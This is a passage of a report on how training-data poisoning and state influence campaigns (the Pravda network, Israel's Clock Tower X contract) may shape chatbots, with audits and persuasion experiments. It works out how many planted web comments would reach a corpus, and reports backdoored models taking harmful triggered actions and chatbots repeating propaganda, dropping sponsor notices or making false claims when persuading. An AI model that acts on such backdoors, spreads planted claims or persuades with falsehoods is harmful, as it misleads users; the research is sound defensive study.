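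Damage to a model's general ability also depends on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with and without corrupted text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share of the corpus, and C and a vary with the size of the model and the length of its training. If a were 1, for example, a tenth of the corrupted share would do a tenth of the damage. This says nothing about politics, but it is another broad effect that clean text dilutes.

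A medical experiment seems to point the other way. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and others placed medical misinformation in 0.001% of a training corpus. Harmful answers to questions designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, although the model did as well as before on standard tests. So no rule about percentages of a whole corpus can hold for every subject. If a medical topic takes up 0.01% of a corpus, planted text equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make up about 9% of all the text on that topic.

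Researchers trying to implant a claim usually use far more than 250 documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 for each false fact, though it did not test for the smallest number that would work. A political outlook would presumably take more, since it involves many questions and the training data already contains plenty of argument about most of them.

### From a comment section to a corpus

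Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a corpus. They split the probability into three stages, each of which counts only the pages that passed the stage before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first stage, they examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they replaced real comments with test text in stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. The standard software for turning web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the test comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the Dolma 3 filters for form, language and quality. The result is

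0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Most would fail immediately because the page has no comments, so the outsider would post on only about 6,500 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with automated tools.

The true rate could be much lower. Sites may block automated posts, and fewer than a quarter of the comment pages in the sample accepted posts from people without an account. The figure also applies to one developer's filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. DFRLab warns that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not mean that any particular model learned from it. Some kinds of third-party text also don't reach the archive. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived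 pages, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load.

The 0.13% is a share of documents, and a short comment is only a small part of a page. If an average page has 1,000 tokens and a comment has 50, comments on 0.13% of all pages would supply about 0.0065% of the tokens. The figure of 190,000 attempts is based on the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment, so it does not estimate how many attempts it would take to change a model's opinion.

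### What remains of a planted preference

Graf and colleagues separately tested simple opinions by planting a preference for one company over another. They used three pairs, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. They pretrained models of five sizes with the planted text and then post-trained them on clean example answers. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the preferred company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

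At the highest dose, 0.1% of tokens, the scores rose by these amounts compared with clean models of the same size:

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

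Before post-training, the preference was about equally strong in models of every size, but afterwards the two largest had lost most of it. These results came from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, which made the text more like ordinary prose, the largest model's shift fell from 18.2 points before post-training to −0.3 after it.

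A hundredth of the planted text still moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after it. Each pair had only 20 test questions, so a difference of two or three points could be chance.

The model learned from about 52 billion tokens, so this smallest dose of 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens. It shifted the model's preference between two companies by 11 points before post-training and by about 2 points after it. In the gibberish experiment, roughly the same amount of text, slightly less in total across the 250 documents, made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

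At 50 tokens each, 520,000 tokens are about 10,000 comments. If each comment had a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting that many into the corpus would take about 8 million attempts. If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the corpus, reaching the same share of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would take about 1.2 million comments and roughly 900 million attempts. A government that scripts its country's newspapers, as China's does, already gets its text into corpora in bulk.

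### Larger models

The decline in the table is uneven and comes from only five small models, so it is weak evidence that planted text would affect commercial models less, though they are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters and receive much more post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation to size. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues added a second stage that trained the models on better and worse answers. Nobody has repeated both experiments under the same conditions.

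Triggered behaviours may survive post-training better in larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used poisoned pretraining data to teach models to take a harmful action when a trigger appeared. After clean post-training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters took the action at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts, while one with 4 billion did so on 93%. One possible reason this differs from Graf and colleagues' result is that clean post-training never includes the trigger and so never corrects the response to it. Post-training does include many ordinary questions, and training on balanced answers to some of them could weaken a preference on others.

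Broad tendencies can also survive post-training when a large amount of text is added to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* reports on a model whose pretraining included many extra copies of text about AI systems behaving well. After post-training, it gave answers that the researchers classed as misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend, 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model with the same post-training but no extra text. But adding text about AI systems behaving badly also resulted in a lower rate than adding none. Even someone who can add large amounts of text to pretraining therefore cannot be sure in which direction it will change the finished assistant's behavior.

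Neither study of planted preferences tested political opinions. A preference for Boeing over Airbus is a single comparison that few users feel strongly about, and developers have little reason to train against it. Developers do test for political bias, so they could remove a planted political slant more thoroughly. However, the fine-tuning experiments found that a political slant on one topic can spread to others, and a test limited to the planted question would miss this.

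### Small languages and open corpora

If 10,000 pages are planted in a language with a billion pages in the corpus, they make up 0.001% of it, compared with 1% in a language with a million pages. Graf and colleagues suggest that speakers of smaller languages may therefore face a greater risk. This is plausible, since Waight and colleagues found a strong slant for languages dominated by one country's media. But Graf and colleagues' filters were built for English and removed most pages in other languages, so the 0.13% figure does not apply to a corpus in Khmer or Belarusian. Models can also carry over some of what they learn in larger languages, which may offset part of the planted text's effect. An experiment that planted the same number of documents in a large and a small language would help measure the difference.

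Publishing a training corpus can help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can study the sources and filtering tools in advance. Graf and colleagues tested one form of this advantage by having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had got through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Outside researchers can also search a public corpus for planted text, as they did for state media in CulturaX, whereas only the developer can search a closed one.

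## Campaigns that publish text for chatbots to learn

The researchers in those experiments planted the text themselves, so they knew what to look for. With a real campaign, investigators have to work out whether the text is meant for chatbots at all. If a chatbot repeats one of the campaign's stories, they also have to establish whether it learned the story in training or had just retrieved it from the web.

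### The Pravda network

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, which is separate from the older website Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and says that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. The sites only republish existing material. Software copies articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and spreads them across the network. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) counted 97 separate sites. Most target a country or a language, and a few cover a subject such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron.

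The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation. The project, an American nonprofit, counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to the whole network for a full year. One site, in Serbian, published more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would fall to about 2 million. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) gives 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024. Many of the articles are copies of one another, so a developer who removes duplicates would keep far fewer.

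Hardly anyone reads the network's sites or Telegram channels. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the 67 channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

The American Sunlight Project reasoned that a propagandist who wanted human readers would have built better sites. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text. Machine translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries. Yet Viginum had found that the operators used search engine optimisation, techniques for making pages rank higher in search results. The project concluded that the most likely audience was the crawlers of search engines and AI developers, and called the tactic LLM grooming.

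Poor design is indirect evidence of a motive, and the project lists two other possible motives. Flooding the web makes people more likely to come across a story, including on other sites that cite the network, as some Wikipedia articles have done. People also tend to believe a claim more readily when they see it repeatedly and from several apparent sources. The operators may also simply want to impress whoever pays them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

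The project's argument from timing is weaker. The project dates the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gives a launch date of April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The operators could still have started targeting chatbots later.

At least one propagandist has stated the aim openly. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network spreads some of Dougan's stories, though NewsGuard names someone else as TigerWeb's owner.

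### Two audits of chatbots' answers

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the story in about a third of their answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no useful reply in 18%.

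Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, using four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. They took five prompts from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about widely debunked claims. The other five prompts closely matched detailed stories on Pravda sites that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
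| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers with a link to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The failure rates differ more than sixfold, but the rates of linking to the network are fairly close, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts, the scoring and the choice of chatbots rather than from how often the chatbots came across the network's pages.

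A third of NewsGuard's prompts deliberately tried to elicit misinformation, which few ordinary users do. NewsGuard did not publish results by prompt style, so readers cannot calculate the rate for neutral questions. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard mixed claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. This objection is only partly fair. NewsGuard classes a refutation as a "debunk", but it counts a claim repeated with a warning as misinformation.

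The lower figure also has a weakness, because each prompt produced 32 answers and most of the chatbots gave the same verdict nearly every time. The 416 answers are therefore much less informative than answers to 416 different questions would be. Results also varied by product, with Gemini supporting the false claim in 13.5% of its answers and Copilot supplying almost all of the links.

Only four of the 34 answers that linked to the network used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's account as one of several "conflicting reports".

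Neither audit was designed to separate what a chatbot learned in training from what it retrieved. A link suggests retrieval, but the chatbot may already have learned the same claim in training. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 answers repeated a story without linking to the network. Some came from two chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have drawn on the Russian outlets whose articles the network copies.

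Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot retrieved a claim from the web or learned it in training. One chatbot told NewsGuard that Ukrainian fighters had reportedly burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, which is almost certainly too soon for a developer to have trained a model on that article and released it. NewsGuard referred to "retrieved data" in its opening sentence, but Meduza changed this to "training data" in its headline. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would be a better test.

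The companies have since replaced the models in both audits, so neither percentage describes a current chatbot.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow prompts, many of them about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, links to it would have appeared in answers to every kind of prompt.

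This argument is open to doubt, because planted text should have the most influence where there is little other text. A campaign that worked only on obscure subjects would produce the same pattern. A newly invented story also creates its own data void, since journalists cannot refute it before it appears. NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, in Ukraine, and six repeated the story as fact. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine, so journalists had nothing to report before the story spread.

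Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network looking for data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but a false answer misleads the user whatever the operators intended. The paper's full title attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation", but its conclusions are less firm, since the researchers call their work preliminary and accept that a campaign could target such gaps.

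### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab looked for effects on training by searching Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to crawl.

Even 40,000 pages are a tiny part of Common Crawl's archive, which added 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl alone. Developers would also filter them. If they kept 5.5%, the share of pages with test comments that passed the Dolma 3 filters, about 2,200 would remain. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is doubtful for the war in Ukraine as a whole, because there is so much other text about it, but 2,200 pages could be most of a model's training text about an obscure claim.

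DFRLab then tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, had memorised. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and compared the continuation with the original.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by Russia's RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the exact text |
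| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No recognisable text |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a group of sites run by Chinese public relations firms | Pages without the article text | No recognisable text |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, also on Glassbridge sites | The full text | Almost the exact text |

The Glassbridge articles are missing because the sites load them with a script, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. The crawler collected the press releases because they do not depend on a script.

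The model probably reproduced the RT article because its training data contained many copies. RT has a large human audience, so this is not evidence that publishing specifically for chatbots works. It also doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers about Ukraine. The model did not reproduce the Doppelgänger pages, possibly because Meta had filtered them out or because the model had learned from them without memorising their wording.

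The test could not cover the Pravda network itself because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its text. Developers rarely release newer base models of that size. It is therefore unknown whether current models have learned from the network. DFRLab also says that only full retraining can repair a model that has learned such material, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest otherwise. Later training changed the models' slant, although it did not always remove a planted slant completely.

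### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The Israeli government has a contract with Clock Tower X that states the aim of influencing chatbots. Clock Tower X is the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Trump's 2020 election campaign for much of its length. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires firms that do such work for foreign governments to file their contracts and published materials with the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's register lists the client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". Havas is a French advertising group.

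According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025), the firm registered on 18 September 2025 for work worth $6 million until the end of that year. Among other tasks, the filed contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reports that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a minimum of 50 million impressions a month.

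The journalist Jack Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, found a December 2025 filing that raised the contract's value to $9 million, and Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts it at $46.5 million. Clock Tower X (2026) filed another written contract with Havas in June 2026, which may explain the difference. The firm also runs social media and advertising campaigns, so only part of these totals pays for influencing chatbots.

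The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identified at least 11 sites. They look like the sites of independent organisations, but a notice on each names the State of Israel. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that the firm was using them to influence search engines and chatbots, and defended the work as transparent and accurate. One site, Allyvia (2026), argues that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would fit Trump's foreign policy. Presumably few other sites discuss that idea, so a chatbot asked about it might have little else to retrieve.

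Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that a partner company, Market Brew, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages the platform picked up. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that the aim was to make information more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question, and that nobody could persuade an AI system directly. Stouffer was describing retrieval, not training, but a filter on training data would probably also keep more of these pages than of Pravda's clumsy translations.

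Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material but gave no data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either.

Drop Site News got a different result with other chatbots in July 2026. When it asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Copilot, which had supplied most of the links to Pravda in the 2025 audit, also cited Parscale's sites.

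In its headline, Drop Site adds that the campaign is "working", a judgement it attributes to disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis. The Perplexity example shows that the chatbot retrieved Allyvia, but Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without it. A researcher could test this by asking the question many times with Allyvia in the search results and many times without it. Drop Site also cites the 250-document result, which was not about opinions.

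The test did expose a problem with disclosure. Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that it was published for Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The law requires the page to name its sponsor, but a chatbot can leave the name out of its summary.

### AI-written propaganda as training data

Israel also pays for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that resembles an American think tank. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the site published more than 100 articles in less than a month and describes its essays as AI-written. The advertising firm behind the site, Piro, has received $900,000 from the Israeli government, according to Responsible Statecraft.

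The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) put 20 questions about this antisemitic conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while Reddit's results affirmed it about seven times as often as they rejected it. Other chatbots may retrieve the article, which draws on ChatGPT's answers.

Later models could also learn from such articles. The American Sunlight Project warned in 2025 of a cycle in which models that have absorbed propaganda write more of it for other models to learn from. Some steps in this cycle have much better evidence than others:

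| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Campaigns publish text that AI has written or translated | Observed in both the Israeli and the Russian campaigns |
| The text enters public web archives | Observed for the Pravda network |
| Developers keep it in their corpora | Unknown for these campaigns |
| AI-written text changes a model's politics | Shown by experiment, as with the Grokipedia articles |
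| The slant grows from one generation of models to the next | Conjecture |

For the last step, the project cites a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and others, which found that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lose the rarer parts of the original data. This loss of variety is different from a build-up of propaganda, but it could matter politically if unpopular opinions were among the parts that disappeared.

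A simple calculation gives the conditions for a build-up. Suppose that a share h of the passages people write about a subject favours one side, and that the share in the current model's corpus is p. The current model writes a fraction m of the passages in the next corpus, and its writing favours that side as often as its own corpus did. The share in the next corpus is then

p′ = (1 − m)·h + m·p

Suppose h is 40% and m is one half. If a campaign supplies 5% of the passages in one corpus and then stops, it raises the share to 43%. The share falls to 41.5% in the next corpus and to 40.75% in the one after. AI-written text prolongs this one-time campaign's effect but does not enlarge it. If the campaign instead supplies 5% of every corpus, the share settles at about 45.7%, so the cycle nearly doubles the campaign's effect, from 3 percentage points to 5.7.

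A slant would keep growing after the campaign stops only if models exaggerated what they learn. If a model's writing differs from h by k times as much as its corpus did, each generation multiplies the difference by m·k. The difference grows only if m·k is greater than 1, so k must exceed 2 when models write half of the text. Some exaggeration is plausible, since post-training strengthened the stances that Olmo 3 had already learned. But the American Sunlight Project estimated neither m nor k, and both probably vary widely between subjects. Developers can also reduce m by filtering out AI-written text, if they can recognise it.

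## How persuasive chatbots are compared with other media

Nobody has yet shown that any of these campaigns changed a reader's opinion through a chatbot. The best measurements of chatbots' influence come from experiments in which researchers tell a model to argue for a position and pay people to talk with it. These experiments show how persuasive chatbots can be when they argue outright. A slant in the training data is usually subtler, and subtle persuasion can have much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36.

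### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, three studies of British adults with a total sample of 76,977. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

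A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word text written by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model and the set-up.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then measured what made the chatbots more persuasive:

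| Change | Gain on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, with the model's size unchanged | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Instructing chatbots to use facts raised it by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving them the user's age, party and opinions helped very little, despite the attention targeted political messages have received since the Cambridge Analytica affair.

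The model that picked the replies was trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had recorded how people's opinions changed. With its help, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without a large laboratory's budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot if it could collect similar data.

The gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share from 78% to 62%. The models made far more claims under this instruction, and more of them were wrong. The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

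A chatbot that combined the most effective settings would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Three elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. More than 2,300 people took part in the United States. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

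The American conversations moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking with a chatbot that supported that candidate than with one that supported the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote |
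|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. The pro-Harris chatbot alone raised Harris's support by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it. All the figures are based on stated intentions, and nobody checked how the participants voted.

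Americans had heard about Trump for years, which probably left a chatbot little to add. Few people had firm views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the same team's chatbot conversations about it produced shifts of more than 10 points.

In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, infer that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If so, training data full of one government's claims could make a chatbot better at arguing for that government, because it would have more material to cite.

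### Chatbots and campaign videos

These experiments did not compare chatbots with another medium. In a survey for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned Americans to talk with a chatbot, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch something unrelated to politics. The chatbot and the campaign video both argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

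The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase gained 13.6 points and a video gained 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

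Chen, Kalla and Le counted how many people came to agree, so a gain of 20 points here does not mean that the average person moved by a fifth of the scale. Someone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counted as much as someone who reversed a strong opinion.

People also spent more time with the chatbots, which typically wrote 614 words, or more than two minutes of reading. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues showed participants a three-minute video of a teacher describing gifted students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. The video moved opinion by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved it by 0.36.

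In a second experiment in that paper, short campaign advertisements were as persuasive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote about 280 words per conversation. The chatbots in the 2026 paper were newer and wrote more than twice as much, so better arguments and longer replies could both explain their lead.

Persuasiveness varied among newer models in a further experiment in November 2025. The average persuasive effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. All four had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. Each participant heard the case against their own prior view, so this gap between liberal and conservative arguments may come from the participants rather than the models.

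### Chatbots and expert persuaders

Skilled people are a harder test for AI than a recorded video because they can answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions that everyone argued for, and had about eight hours of paid preparation and a chance to win £1,000.

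| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. None of the 275 people in these groups beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

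The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and reported learning less from it, while their ratings of its warmth fell less. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims also persuaded more, and the number of claims statistically explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups.

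This is good evidence that quantity matters, but the reason is unclear. The effects of more claims may add up, or more claims may raise the chance of including the one argument that convinces a particular person, or they may simply make a case look strong. The limits also changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Chen, Kalla and Le's results fit this account less well. They told some chatbots to use facts, the same instruction that had worked for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Conversations in which the chatbot urged some action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees.

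An ordinary chatbot has no reason to write slowly, so the limits help explain its advantage more than they help predict its influence. They also suggest that the advantage might shrink in speech, where a listener can take in only so many words a minute. The experiment tested only text, though the canvassers normally work face to face.

Readers' judgments of whether a persuader had lied also had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. A chatbot that learned false claims from its training data could therefore repeat them without making the conversation less convincing.

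#### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion does not always change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations have sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, discussing that work, note that the effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at prompting action.

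The researchers therefore tested donations separately. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

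### The persuasion rate

Opinion scales, votes and donations are hard to compare directly. Economists often convert such results into a persuasion rate, the percentage of people who adopt a view because of a message, among those who receive it and would not otherwise have held the view:

f = (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀) · (1 − b)]

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of people who hold the view in places or groups with and without the message, e₁ and e₀ are the shares who received it, and b is the share who would hold the view without any message.

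Suppose that a partisan television channel becomes available in some towns but not in others. The party it favours wins 50.6% of the vote in the towns with the channel and 50% elsewhere. If 10% of voters in the first group of towns watch it, and nobody watches it elsewhere, the persuasion rate is

0.006 / (0.10 × 0.50) = 12%

The channel changed the result by only 0.6 points, but it persuaded about one in eight of the viewers who did not already support the party. This persuasion rate depends heavily on the size of the audience. The same change in the vote would imply a rate of 3% if 40% of voters watched, and 24% if 5% watched.

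Fox News, the conservative American channel, reached some towns' cable systems before others. *The Fox News Effect* (2007) estimates that the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. It also estimates that the channel convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers, depending on how one measures the audience.

In a survey experiment, the exposure is known because everyone in one group receives the message and nobody in the other does. The missing quantity is b, the share of people who would have agreed without the message. If b was 40% for the immigration policy in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, the persuasion rate was 0.203 / 0.60, or 34%, for the chatbots and 22.5% for the video. A different value of b would change both rates, but the chatbots' rate would still be 1.5 times the video's.

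The same calculation gives a much lower persuasion rate for a chatbot promoting a presidential candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot raised her support by 2.1 points. If half of the participants would have chosen Harris anyway, the persuasion rate was 0.021 / 0.50, or about 4%.

| Message | Outcome | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots on immigration (Chen, Kalla and Le) | Opinion, straight after the conversation | 34%, if 40% already agreed |
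| Campaign video on immigration (Chen, Kalla and Le) | Opinion, straight after the video | 22.5%, if 40% already agreed |
| Pro-Harris chatbot (Lin and colleagues) | Stated vote, straight after the conversation | 4%, if half already supported Harris |
| Fox News (*The Fox News Effect*) | Votes in an election | 3% to 28% |

The gap between the two chatbot results is far wider than the gap between the chatbots and the video. Persuasion may therefore depend more on how settled people's views already are than on whether the message comes from a chatbot.

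### Broadcasting and election campaigns

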